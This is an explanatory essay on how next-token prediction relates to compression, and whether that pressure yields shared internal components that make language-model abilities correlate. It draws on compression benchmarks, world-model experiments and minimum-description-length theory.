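# Compression pressure and shared representations as an explanation of correlated abilities in language models

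## Prediction as compression, and the argument from compression to correlated abilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on large amounts of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. This single training task produces models that write code, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about history, and a model that is better than other models at one of these tasks is usually better at the rest.

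One explanation for that pattern comes from information theory. Predicting text well and compressing it into few bits are the same task, and compression favours storing common structure once instead of many times. According to this explanation, different abilities therefore come to depend on the same internal parts, so they improve and decline together. If that is right, developers will find it hard to strengthen or remove one ability without affecting others.

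### From probabilities to bits

The quantity that training lowers is the prediction loss, which much of the literature calls cross-entropy loss: the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{prediction loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A token takes zero bits to encode if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, and one more bit for each further halving of the probability.

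The bits here are literal. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to encode a text as a string of zeros and ones of almost exactly this length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, in a fixed order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the actual token's slice, gets the model's probabilities for the next token, and divides the slice in the same way, repeating this to the end of the text.

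In this example, a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The position of each slice depends on the order of the tokens, and we assume the actual slices fall as follows.

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval the encoder keeps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 to 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 39/64 to 40/64 | 1/64 |
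| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 78/128 to 79/128 | 1/128 |

The final width is the product of the four probabilities, 1/128 or $2^{-7}$. Every binary fraction that begins 0.1001110 lies inside the final interval, so the encoder sends only those seven digits. Seven bits is also the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the four tokens, so the prediction loss on this text is 7/4, or 1.75 bits per token.

To recover the text, the decoder needs the seven digits, the number of tokens and a copy of the same model. It makes the same first division, finds that the number lies in the upper half, and outputs the token assigned to that half. It then feeds that token to the model to get the next division, and continues this way until it has recovered the text exactly.

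The code in the example matches the ideal length exactly because every probability is a power of two and the slices line up with binary fractions. In general, the code can run up to two bits over the ideal for the whole message, however long, which is negligible over a million tokens. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four letters "AIXI" with a toy model whose final interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. The ideal length is about 5.7 bits, and the code takes 7.

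When a developer lowers a model's prediction loss on some text, the file into which the model could compress that text shrinks by the same number of bits. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 sets a lower limit on this compression. No code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Text has plenty of this uncertainty because writers have choices, and training cannot remove it.

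### Bits per character and compression rate

Loss per token is a poor way to compare models because their tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, may produce tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens take more bits to encode. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses bits per character (BPC), the total number of bits needed to encode a text divided by its number of characters, so a lower value means better compression.

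Software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits. For example, the tokenizer in *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) averages 3.92 bytes per token on web text, and an ordinary next-token model in the paper reaches a loss of 2.6 in natural units. That is 3.75 bits per token, or about 0.96 bits per byte.

The compression rate is the same measure expressed as a percentage, the ideal encoded size of a text divided by its original size in bytes. A byte has eight bits, so a rate of 6.00% is 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 bits per byte. For plain English, where each character takes one byte, this is also 0.48 BPC. Accented letters and most non-Latin scripts take two to four bytes per character, so bits per byte and BPC differ for text that contains them.

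Badger and Neligeorge cite 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia text for gzip, an everyday compression program. On a harder collection of mixed text, they cite 0.54 for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3.

### Language models as compressors of text, images and sound

Later work on compression still starts from an experiment by Delétang and colleagues, although stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. They attached an arithmetic coder to already trained models, chiefly Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with up to 70 billion parameters, and compressed three one-gigabyte files. One held the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia (enwik9), one held small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and one held recorded speech from audiobooks. The models received the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes. For comparison, the researchers also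 trained some very small models on only the first tenth of the Wikipedia file.

The table gives compression rates in per cent, with the conventional programs working on each file whole.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
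| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The results in the two middle columns are surprising because Chinchilla was trained on web pages, books and code, yet it compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for these, while its results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%, with no explanation for the difference. The ranking is the same either way.) The small Wikipedia model compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the image file. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large models' success to in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to patterns in the bytes it has just received, without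 any change to its parameters. This gives some support to the compression argument, which relies on shared components such as a general pattern-finder that works on both prose and pixels.

This evidence is also weaker than it looks. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so the 8.3% may partly reflect passages the model had effectively memorised. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested for this effect by compressing texts from 83 successive months. The first LLaMA model and its successor, Llama 2, compressed Wikipedia articles about equally well up to 2020, when the first model's training data ends. On later articles, the first model's compression worsened sharply, while Llama 2's held up much better. Li and colleagues also report that all their models failed to compress images and audio. They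 fed in raw bytes through special byte tokens, whereas Delétang and colleagues recoded the bytes as ordinary text characters, which may account for some of the disagreement. The ability to compress images does not seem to carry over to every input format.

The table's last column counts the model as part of the compressed file, because the decoder needs it. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and here they compress a single gigabyte. If the rates in the table held for larger files, Chinchilla would need to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text before its total, including the model, was smaller than LZMA2's. With their small models, Delétang and colleagues found that every file size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save. Alternatively, a prequential code encodes each new piece of data with a model trained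 only on the earlier pieces, so its total includes the training program but not the parameters. The prediction loss that developers minimise corresponds to the raw rate, which does not count the model, and this matters later in the argument.

Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. To do this, one appends each possible next byte to the text, measures how much the compressed file grows, and gives a byte that adds $k$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip and had it continue an article about the House of Lords. Gzip produced gibberish, while Chinchilla produced sensible sentences about peers. The equivalence of prediction and compression is a theorem, but it doesn't establish the further claim that good compression brings useful abilities.

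### How compression came to stand for intelligence

The further claim is old. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that mixes the forecasts of every possible prediction program, giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that short programs count for more. Its total code length on any text exceeds that of any particular program $q$ by at most $\ell(q)$ bits:

$$-\log_2 S(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 q(x_{1:n}) + \ell(q).$$

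If a 10,000-bit program predicts a source well, Solomonoff's predictor does at most 0.01 bits per token worse over a million tokens. No computer can run this predictor, because it would have to run all programs, but it gives a precise sense in which finding short descriptions and predicting well are the same activity.

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed a text compression benchmark as an alternative to the Turing test. He reasoned that answering "What are roses?" takes much the same knowledge as filling the blank in "Roses are ___". Earlier experiments with human guessers had put an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character on the entropy of English narrative, and the best program he tried reached 1.86 on *Alice in Wonderland*. (Llama 3.1's 0.54 bits per byte is not directly comparable with the human figure, which is for stories reduced to 26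 letters and a space.) He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that better compressors made more use of syntax and meaning. Following Schmidhuber and Heil, Mahoney (2000) combined a neural network with an arithmetic coder, broadly as Delétang and colleagues later did with Chinchilla. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he called modelling natural language "AI-hard".

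Marcus Hutter, later one of Delétang's co-authors, launched a cash prize based on the idea in 2006. The contest page, Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, invites entrants to compress the same billion bytes of Wikipedia within about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, with the decompression program counted in the total. It lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes from September 2024, or 11.1% of the original size. Chinchilla's 8.3% would not qualify, because counting the model itself would put the total some 140 gigabytes over the record. An essay also titled *Hutter Prize* complains that such rules leave the contest "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", the regularities by which loss falls as models and data grow. That seems a fair criticism of the contest, but it doesn't bear on the underlying idea.

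Two talks in 2023 carried the idea over to large language models. Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, announced one by Jack Rae of OpenAI, "Compression for AGI", whose abstract says that models which compress their data better learn "more fundamental and general capabilities" from it. The other was by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and a transcript appears in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. Sutskever asked his audience to picture a very good compressor $C$ and two datasets, $X$ and $Y$. Compressing them together should cost no more than compressing them apart:

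$$C(X, Y) \le C(X) + C(Y).$$

Any saving comes from structure that the two share and the compressor has found. Mahoney had measured a small example of this years earlier. One program compressed the whole Hardy novel to about 95% of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately.

Sutskever's ideal compressor was Kolmogorov's, which replaces data with the shortest program that outputs it. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is not computable. He suggested that training a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, is a modest version of the same search over programs. He offered this as an analogy, without proof, and it has limits. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts an audience member's objection that the order of the data matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov's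 compressor. Sutskever has since become less impressed with the results. In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### The argument in five claims

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, so a model that beats another at coding will more often than not beat it at mathematics and general knowledge too. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models and found that average scores in all three areas rise almost linearly as bits per character (BPC) falls.

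The explanation from compression, spelled out, makes five claims.

1. Prediction rewards modelling the source of the text. People write while knowing facts, doing sums and following rules, and a model with internal structure that tracks these things predicts their writing better than one that only registers which words follow which.
2. It is cheaper to store common structure once. If program code and mathematical proofs both require keeping track of what a name refers to, one component that serves both takes fewer bits than two.
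3. Training finds such solutions. Networks that come out of gradient descent really do contain shared components.
4. Abilities therefore correlate across models. A model with better shared components is better at everything that rests on them.
5. Targeted training therefore cannot separate them. To raise or remove one ability, training has to alter components that other abilities also use.

People who hold this view tend to present the claims in this list as a single argument, but each claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

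Even the first step of the argument needs more than the equivalence of prediction and compression, which also holds for gzip. Prediction loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are spelling, idiom and stock phrases. Suppose a model without arithmetic uses ten extra bits on each sum, and a sum appears once in 100,000 tokens. Learning arithmetic then lowers the loss by only 0.0001 bits per token, and many easier improvements compete with it.

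Even if models predict better by capturing the structure behind the text, they may not benefit from sharing components between abilities. Two abilities may have little in common, or adapting one component to both may take so much extra machinery that sharing saves nothing. Any saving would also be in model size, which prediction loss does not penalize. A network with spare capacity can represent the same structure twice without doing worse on its training text. Any pressure to share must then come from something else, such as limited capacity, limited data or the way gradient descent works.

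Training may also fail to find a short, shared description even if one exists. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which weighs every possible program, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and stops when the compute budget runs out.

The step from shared components to correlated scores can fail for a different reason. If all models had equally good shared components, the differences between their scores would come entirely from the parts that are not shared between subjects, and the scores need not correlate at all. Scores can also correlate without any shared components. A developer could train one network on code and another on history and sell them as a single package. A package with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text would very likely outscore a smaller one in both subjects, though no component served both. The correlation alone is therefore weak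 evidence that shared components cause it.

A correlation between abilities across models trained in the usual way is weak evidence about targeted training, in which a developer tries to change one ability and keep the others fixed. Height and weight correlate among adults, for example, but people can gain weight without growing taller. Even if abilities share a component, one of them may also depend on steps that no other ability uses, and a developer could target those steps.

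## Why predicting text better rewards modelling what produced it

A network can lower its prediction loss a long way without a world model, meaning internal structure that tracks the state or the rules of whatever produced the text. For example, a model might have to complete the sentence "The 14:10 train ran 25 minutes late and left at 14:", where the two missing digits are one token. The table shows how the loss on the right answer, 35, falls as the model learns more structure. For simplicity, the model spreads its probability evenly over the choices it has not ruled out.

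| What the model has picked up | Choices left | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits come next | 100 | 6.6 |
| Minutes stop at 59 | 60 | 5.9 |
| People favour multiples of five | 12 | 3.6 |
| A late train leaves after its scheduled time | 9 | 3.2 |
| The sum itself, with 95% confidence | 1 | 0.07 |

Simple habits of notation take the cost from 6.6 bits to 3.6. The last 3 bits or so require addition.

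Training should probably find the simple regularities first, because they help almost everywhere. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, so matching how often each word occurs improves nearly all its predictions at once. Learning grammar also helps in every sentence. Once a network has learned these regularities, most of the loss it can still remove comes from tokens that depend on a fact, on somebody's plan or on what caused what. The network can reduce that loss only by modelling the fact, the plan or the cause.

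### The culprit's name

Sutskever gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He describes a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page, and the model has to predict the next word. The model can use grammar to tell that the word is a name, and can narrow the options to the main characters by counting how often each name appears in the book. It can then improve its prediction by working out who did it. Sutskever's general claim, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* also reports, is that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

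He also described an early OpenAI experiment in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network was not trained to identify opinions, but a reviewer's opinion affects which words come next.

A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". He said that understanding is hard to define, but prediction error is easy to measure and reduce. This is a good reason to train on prediction, but it doesn't show that any particular drop in error came from understanding. A predictor could guess the murderer from the conventions of the genre, for example by avoiding the most obvious suspect. If this raises the probability it assigns to the culprit's name from 1/4 to 1/2, its error on the name falls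 from 2 bits to 1, which is half of the possible reduction, without it having followed the plot.

Prediction rewards modelling the whole process behind a text, including its writer. To predict a crime novel, it helps to model the novelist's misdirection as well as the crime. Where many writers share a false belief, prediction rewards reproducing it. In an earlier interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever disputed that this kind of imitation prevents a model from surpassing the people it imitates.

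### What a rare skill is worth

The reward for a skill, in bits per token, is

$$\text{reward} = f \times s,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of tokens on which the skill helps and $s$ is the average number of bits it saves on each of them. The saving counts from what the model could already do without the skill. In the train example, addition is worth 3.1 bits to a model that has the cheap regularities, and not the full 6.6.

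Suppose the novel has four equally likely suspects. Encoding the culprit's name then takes 2 bits, so solving the crime saves at most 2 bits. If a token like this comes up once in 100,000, the saving is at most 2/100,000, or 0.00002 bits per token, which is a fifth of the 0.0001 bits that learning arithmetic saved in the first section's example.

Even a reward this small can shape a model because training runs are long. In a trillion tokens, the occasion arises ten million times, saving a total of 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Each step of gradient descent uses one batch of text, and a batch of four million tokens would contain about 40 of these occasions. When the model predicts a rare token badly, that token contributes about as much to the update as a common token predicted equally badly. The contributions from rare tokens are infrequent, but they keep pointing in a similar direction,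 while those from unrelated tokens tend to cancel over many batches.

A component inside the network may also have more than one use, in which case its reward is the sum over all of them:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_i f_i \, s_i.$$

Keeping track of who knows what helps a model predict who will be named as the murderer, and also helps it predict witness statements, office emails and jokes. A component that helps too little with any one kind of text to be worth having may still be worth having for its combined benefit across all of them. Prediction could therefore favour components that several abilities share, though the storage a component needs is a separate matter.

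The same arithmetic suggests why rare skills may come late. A regularity that saves 0.02 bits per token has a thousand times the detective skill's reward, so it will dominate the early adjustments. The saving $s$ may also stay near zero until other skills are in place, since information about alibis doesn't improve predictions if the network cannot yet tell the characters apart. If the computing budget runs out before those other skills develop, the model never acquires the rare one.

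### A board learned from lists of moves

To find out what networks learn, as opposed to what training rewards, researchers train them on data whose source they know exactly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used the board game Othello as the source. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc.

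The researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from the moves before it. They gave it no board and no rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. The network still learned to propose legal moves with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible explanations. The network might exploit superficial statistics of the move lists, or it might keep an internal record of the board.

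A probe, a small separate program trained to read some fact off a network's internal activity, can help tell these apart. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that probes could recover the state of the board, at first only with a fairly complicated readout. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network marks squares as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Once the researchers looked for that, a simple linear readout worked. They then changed the activity directly, so an empty square registered as occupied by the current player, and the network's predicted moves changed. The edit is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the network uses the information to choose moves, not only that the information is present. In networks with few layers, the encoding did not play this causal role.

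Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples and reported up to 99% accuracy.

Othello is close to the most favourable case one could design, because every token depends on the board. If 10 of 50 empty squares are legal moves, knowing which ones saves $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits on every move, over 100,000 times the reward for solving the detective novel. So the result shows that next-token training can produce a world model when the reward is very large, but most skills in ordinary text bring a far smaller reward.

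### Beliefs about a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, but text usually leaves the state of its source uncertain. The best a predictor can do then is assign a probability to each possible state and update those probabilities with every token.

A simple example is a machine with two hidden modes. It prints 1 three times out of four in mode A and one time out of four in mode B. Otherwise it prints 0, and after each symbol it switches mode with probability 1/10. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 should put the probability of mode A at 3/4. Allowing for a switch brings this down to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. After a second 1, the same two steps give 0.8. This probability captures everything in the past symbols that helps predict future ones, so it is all an ideal predictor needs to keep.

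Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on processes of this kind. When a process has three hidden states, the running probabilities of those states define a point inside a triangle. In the process they studied, the possible points form a fractal, and a linear readout of the network's activity reproduced it. The networks also had distinct representations for some beliefs that imply the same odds for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. A transformer reuses activity from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training rewards it for representing information that only becomes useful later.

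These processes have only a few hidden states, and small networks can predict them almost as well as possible. Language models are far from predicting human text that well.

### What a capable agent must contain

Each of these experiments concerns particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about any agent that meets a standard of competence, regardless of its design or training. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two possible actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. To meet the standard, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would on every goal made up of at most $n$ steps.

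Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Then the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts $\hat{P}$ by offering the agent bets. Suppose $P$ is 0.3. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: in 100 tries of the action being tested, the particular next state follows at most $k$ times, or it follows more than $k$ times. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is below 30 and "at most $k$" from 30 upwards. The experimenter varies $k$, finds where the choice switches, and divides that value by 100. An imperfect agent switches less precisely, which is why the estimate has an error bound. With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the bound is 0.07, and reducing it to 0.007 requires goals about a hundred times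 as long.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with goal length at about the rate the theorem predicts. However, they also proved that an agent whose goals involve only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without encoding any transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, though $\delta$ must be below 1/2 for agents that act partly at random. The extended theorem also requires competence at far fewer goals.

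The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. A base model predicts text and pursues no goals, so the theorem applies at most to models that post-training has turned into agents, and only in environments where they are reliably good at long tasks. The recovered world model is a list of transition probabilities, and an agent that stored them in a lookup table would satisfy the theorem as well as one that used a few compact laws. Richens and colleagues add that the agent need not use the world model for planning. So even where the theorem applies, it gives no reason to expect components that serve several abilities.

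### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for prediction. In any world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model has recovered the rules if the next tokens it considers possible are exactly the valid ones in every situation. But a model that is almost always right about the next token may have recovered none of the rules.

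Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column probability 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its move is valid in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. By the reward formula, knowing which column is full saves $\log_2(7/6) \approx 0.22$ bits when one column is full, but this saving is available only near the end of a game.

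They then built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, generated turn-by-turn directions between pairs of points, and trained three transformers to predict the next turn. One was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered, and one on random walks. All three predicted legal turns almost every time, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal activity. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

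Vafa and colleagues added stricter tests. These check whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and different continuations after routes that lead to different situations. In the table, a perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the share of routes that were valid when the researchers replaced the network's choices with random legal turns, at the stated probability per turn.

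| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The street map implied by the best network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that passed over other streets. Adding errors to correct directions at the network's error rate gave a much cleaner map, so occasional mistakes do not explain the result.

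A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so training on such routes gives a network almost no reward for learning how. Random routes reach the same intersections by many different paths, so an accurate map is more useful for predicting them. The network trained on random routes also had more data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason it did better. A network with as many parameters, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of routes with altered street lengths, did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on synthetic games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

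Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in full-scale language models given puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 on that test. (The paper's text reports 0.40 or below for every model, but its table lists one at 0.53.) Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores may be out of date.

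### Right orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well can use what it learned for something else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

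If the network had arrived at Newton's mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces, since the force follows from the masses and the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. They then gave its predictions for five different samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit data. The program returned a different law for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same program found the correct law every time when it was run on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

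Vafa and colleagues also ran a test on Othello. They gave every board a random label, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move lists that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When a network was used to reconstruct the full board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. This seems to conflict with the finding by Shai and colleagues that networks preserve distinctions they will need later, although the Othello networks only tended to merge such boards and did not merge them completely.

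*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the orbit network lacked some of what it needed to find Newton's law. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours in space, and it never fully did. The paper also reports that a transformer given a long history of past data learns something like Kepler's account, which fits an ellipse to the whole orbit, while one given a short history learns something like Newton's, which works out the next step from local forces.

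This seems the most serious reply, since Kepler's ellipses are a world model too. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict every position. The force on a planet is also proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions can therefore hardly infer the mass, and we should expect some failure across unfamiliar solar systems. But the difficulty of inferring mass would not explain a law that doesn't depend on distance, or why the law changed from sample to sample.

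### When shortcuts are enough

Exact prediction in every possible situation requires the rules, but no language model is exact, so in practice the benefit of learning them depends on how much loss the shortcuts leave. A shortcut is enough when the cases it gets wrong are rare in the training text or add few bits each to the loss. A world model becomes worth learning when the text reaches the same situation by many different paths, when an error about the situation makes many later predictions worse, or when there are too many cases to learn one by one.

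A network could store the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, since there are only 10,000 pairs. Adding ten-digit numbers requires a general method, because there are about $10^{20}$ pairs, far more than there are tokens in any training set. But most sums that people write down are small. A network could therefore predict nearly all the arithmetic in its training text from a table and a few rules of thumb, and then fail on long sums, which contribute little to its loss. Vafa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nikankin and others that found something like this inside a language model, which used a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than a single method.

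The difference matters for correlated abilities because a collection of shortcuts gives different tasks little in common. If the orbit network used one rule for positions and unrelated rules for forces, improving its predictions of orbits would not have improved its predictions of forces. Text that uses the same facts in many ways should favour a common model more strongly, just as random routes favoured a better map than shortest routes did. Ordinary text probably does this for some subjects and not others, so good prediction is better evidence of a world model in subjects that people write about from many angles.

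## When storing a shared component once shortens the description

A component can lower the prediction loss on many kinds of text, but the loss is the same whether the network stores that component once or ten times. To argue for sharing, we therefore need a measure that adds the size of the model to the size of the compressed text.

### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text to a receiver who has no model. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model $M$ and then the text, encoded with that model's probabilities:

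$$\text{description length} = L(M) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_M(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the sum is the prediction loss multiplied by the number of tokens. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model with the smallest total.

For example, suppose a small model takes 500 bits to describe and encodes a text at 2.0 bits per token, while a larger model takes 3,000 bits to describe and encodes it at 1.8. For 10,000 tokens, the totals are 20,500 and 21,000 bits, so the small model gives the shorter description. For 100,000 tokens, the totals are 200,500 and 183,000 bits, so the larger model does, because its savings on the longer text exceed the extra 2,500 bits needed to describe it.

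The sender also needs a code for the models. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* numbers the candidates. With nine candidates, it takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits to name one. With an endless list, model number $k$ takes $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits, so the first model takes one bit and the thousandth takes about 21. The thousandth model is therefore worth choosing over the first only if it shortens the encoded text by at least 20 more bits.

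Neural networks have no obvious numbering of this kind. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the sender has to round the parameters to some precision, and the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. (A prequential code avoids this choice because it never states the parameters.)

### Kolmogorov complexity and shared information

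A two-part code depends on which models one allows. Kolmogorov complexity allows every computer program. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as input. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that outputs them almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list itself.

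The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits one saves by describing them together:

$$I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y).$$

This is the gap between the two sides of Sutskever's inequality when compressed length is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the form $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$, the number of bits that knowing $y$ saves in describing $x$. The two forms agree up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the complexities.

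Since $K$ is not computable, researchers estimate it with real compressors. The size of a compressed file plus its decompressor is an upper bound on $K(x)$. But an estimate of mutual information is a difference between such bounds, so it can be too high or too low. For example, the 5% Mahoney saved by compressing a Hardy novel whole rather than in parts depends on his program as well as on the novel.

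Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference is negligible for a terabyte of text, but it could determine whether sharing a component of a few thousand bits shortens the description.

### The condition for sharing

Suppose a component takes $L$ bits to state and is useful for $k$ kinds of text. Calling the component and adapting it takes another $a$ bits for each kind of text. If the component tracks what a name refers to, those $a$ bits might specify whether the name is introduced by an assignment, as in a computer program, or by a phrase like "let $x$ be a prime", as in a proof.

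Separate copies cost $kL$ bits, and a single shared copy costs $L + ka$. Sharing therefore gives the shorter description when

$$L + ka < kL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a < L\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

With $L = 4{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the limit on $a$ is 3,600 bits.

| Cost of each use, $a$ | One shared copy | Ten separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 |
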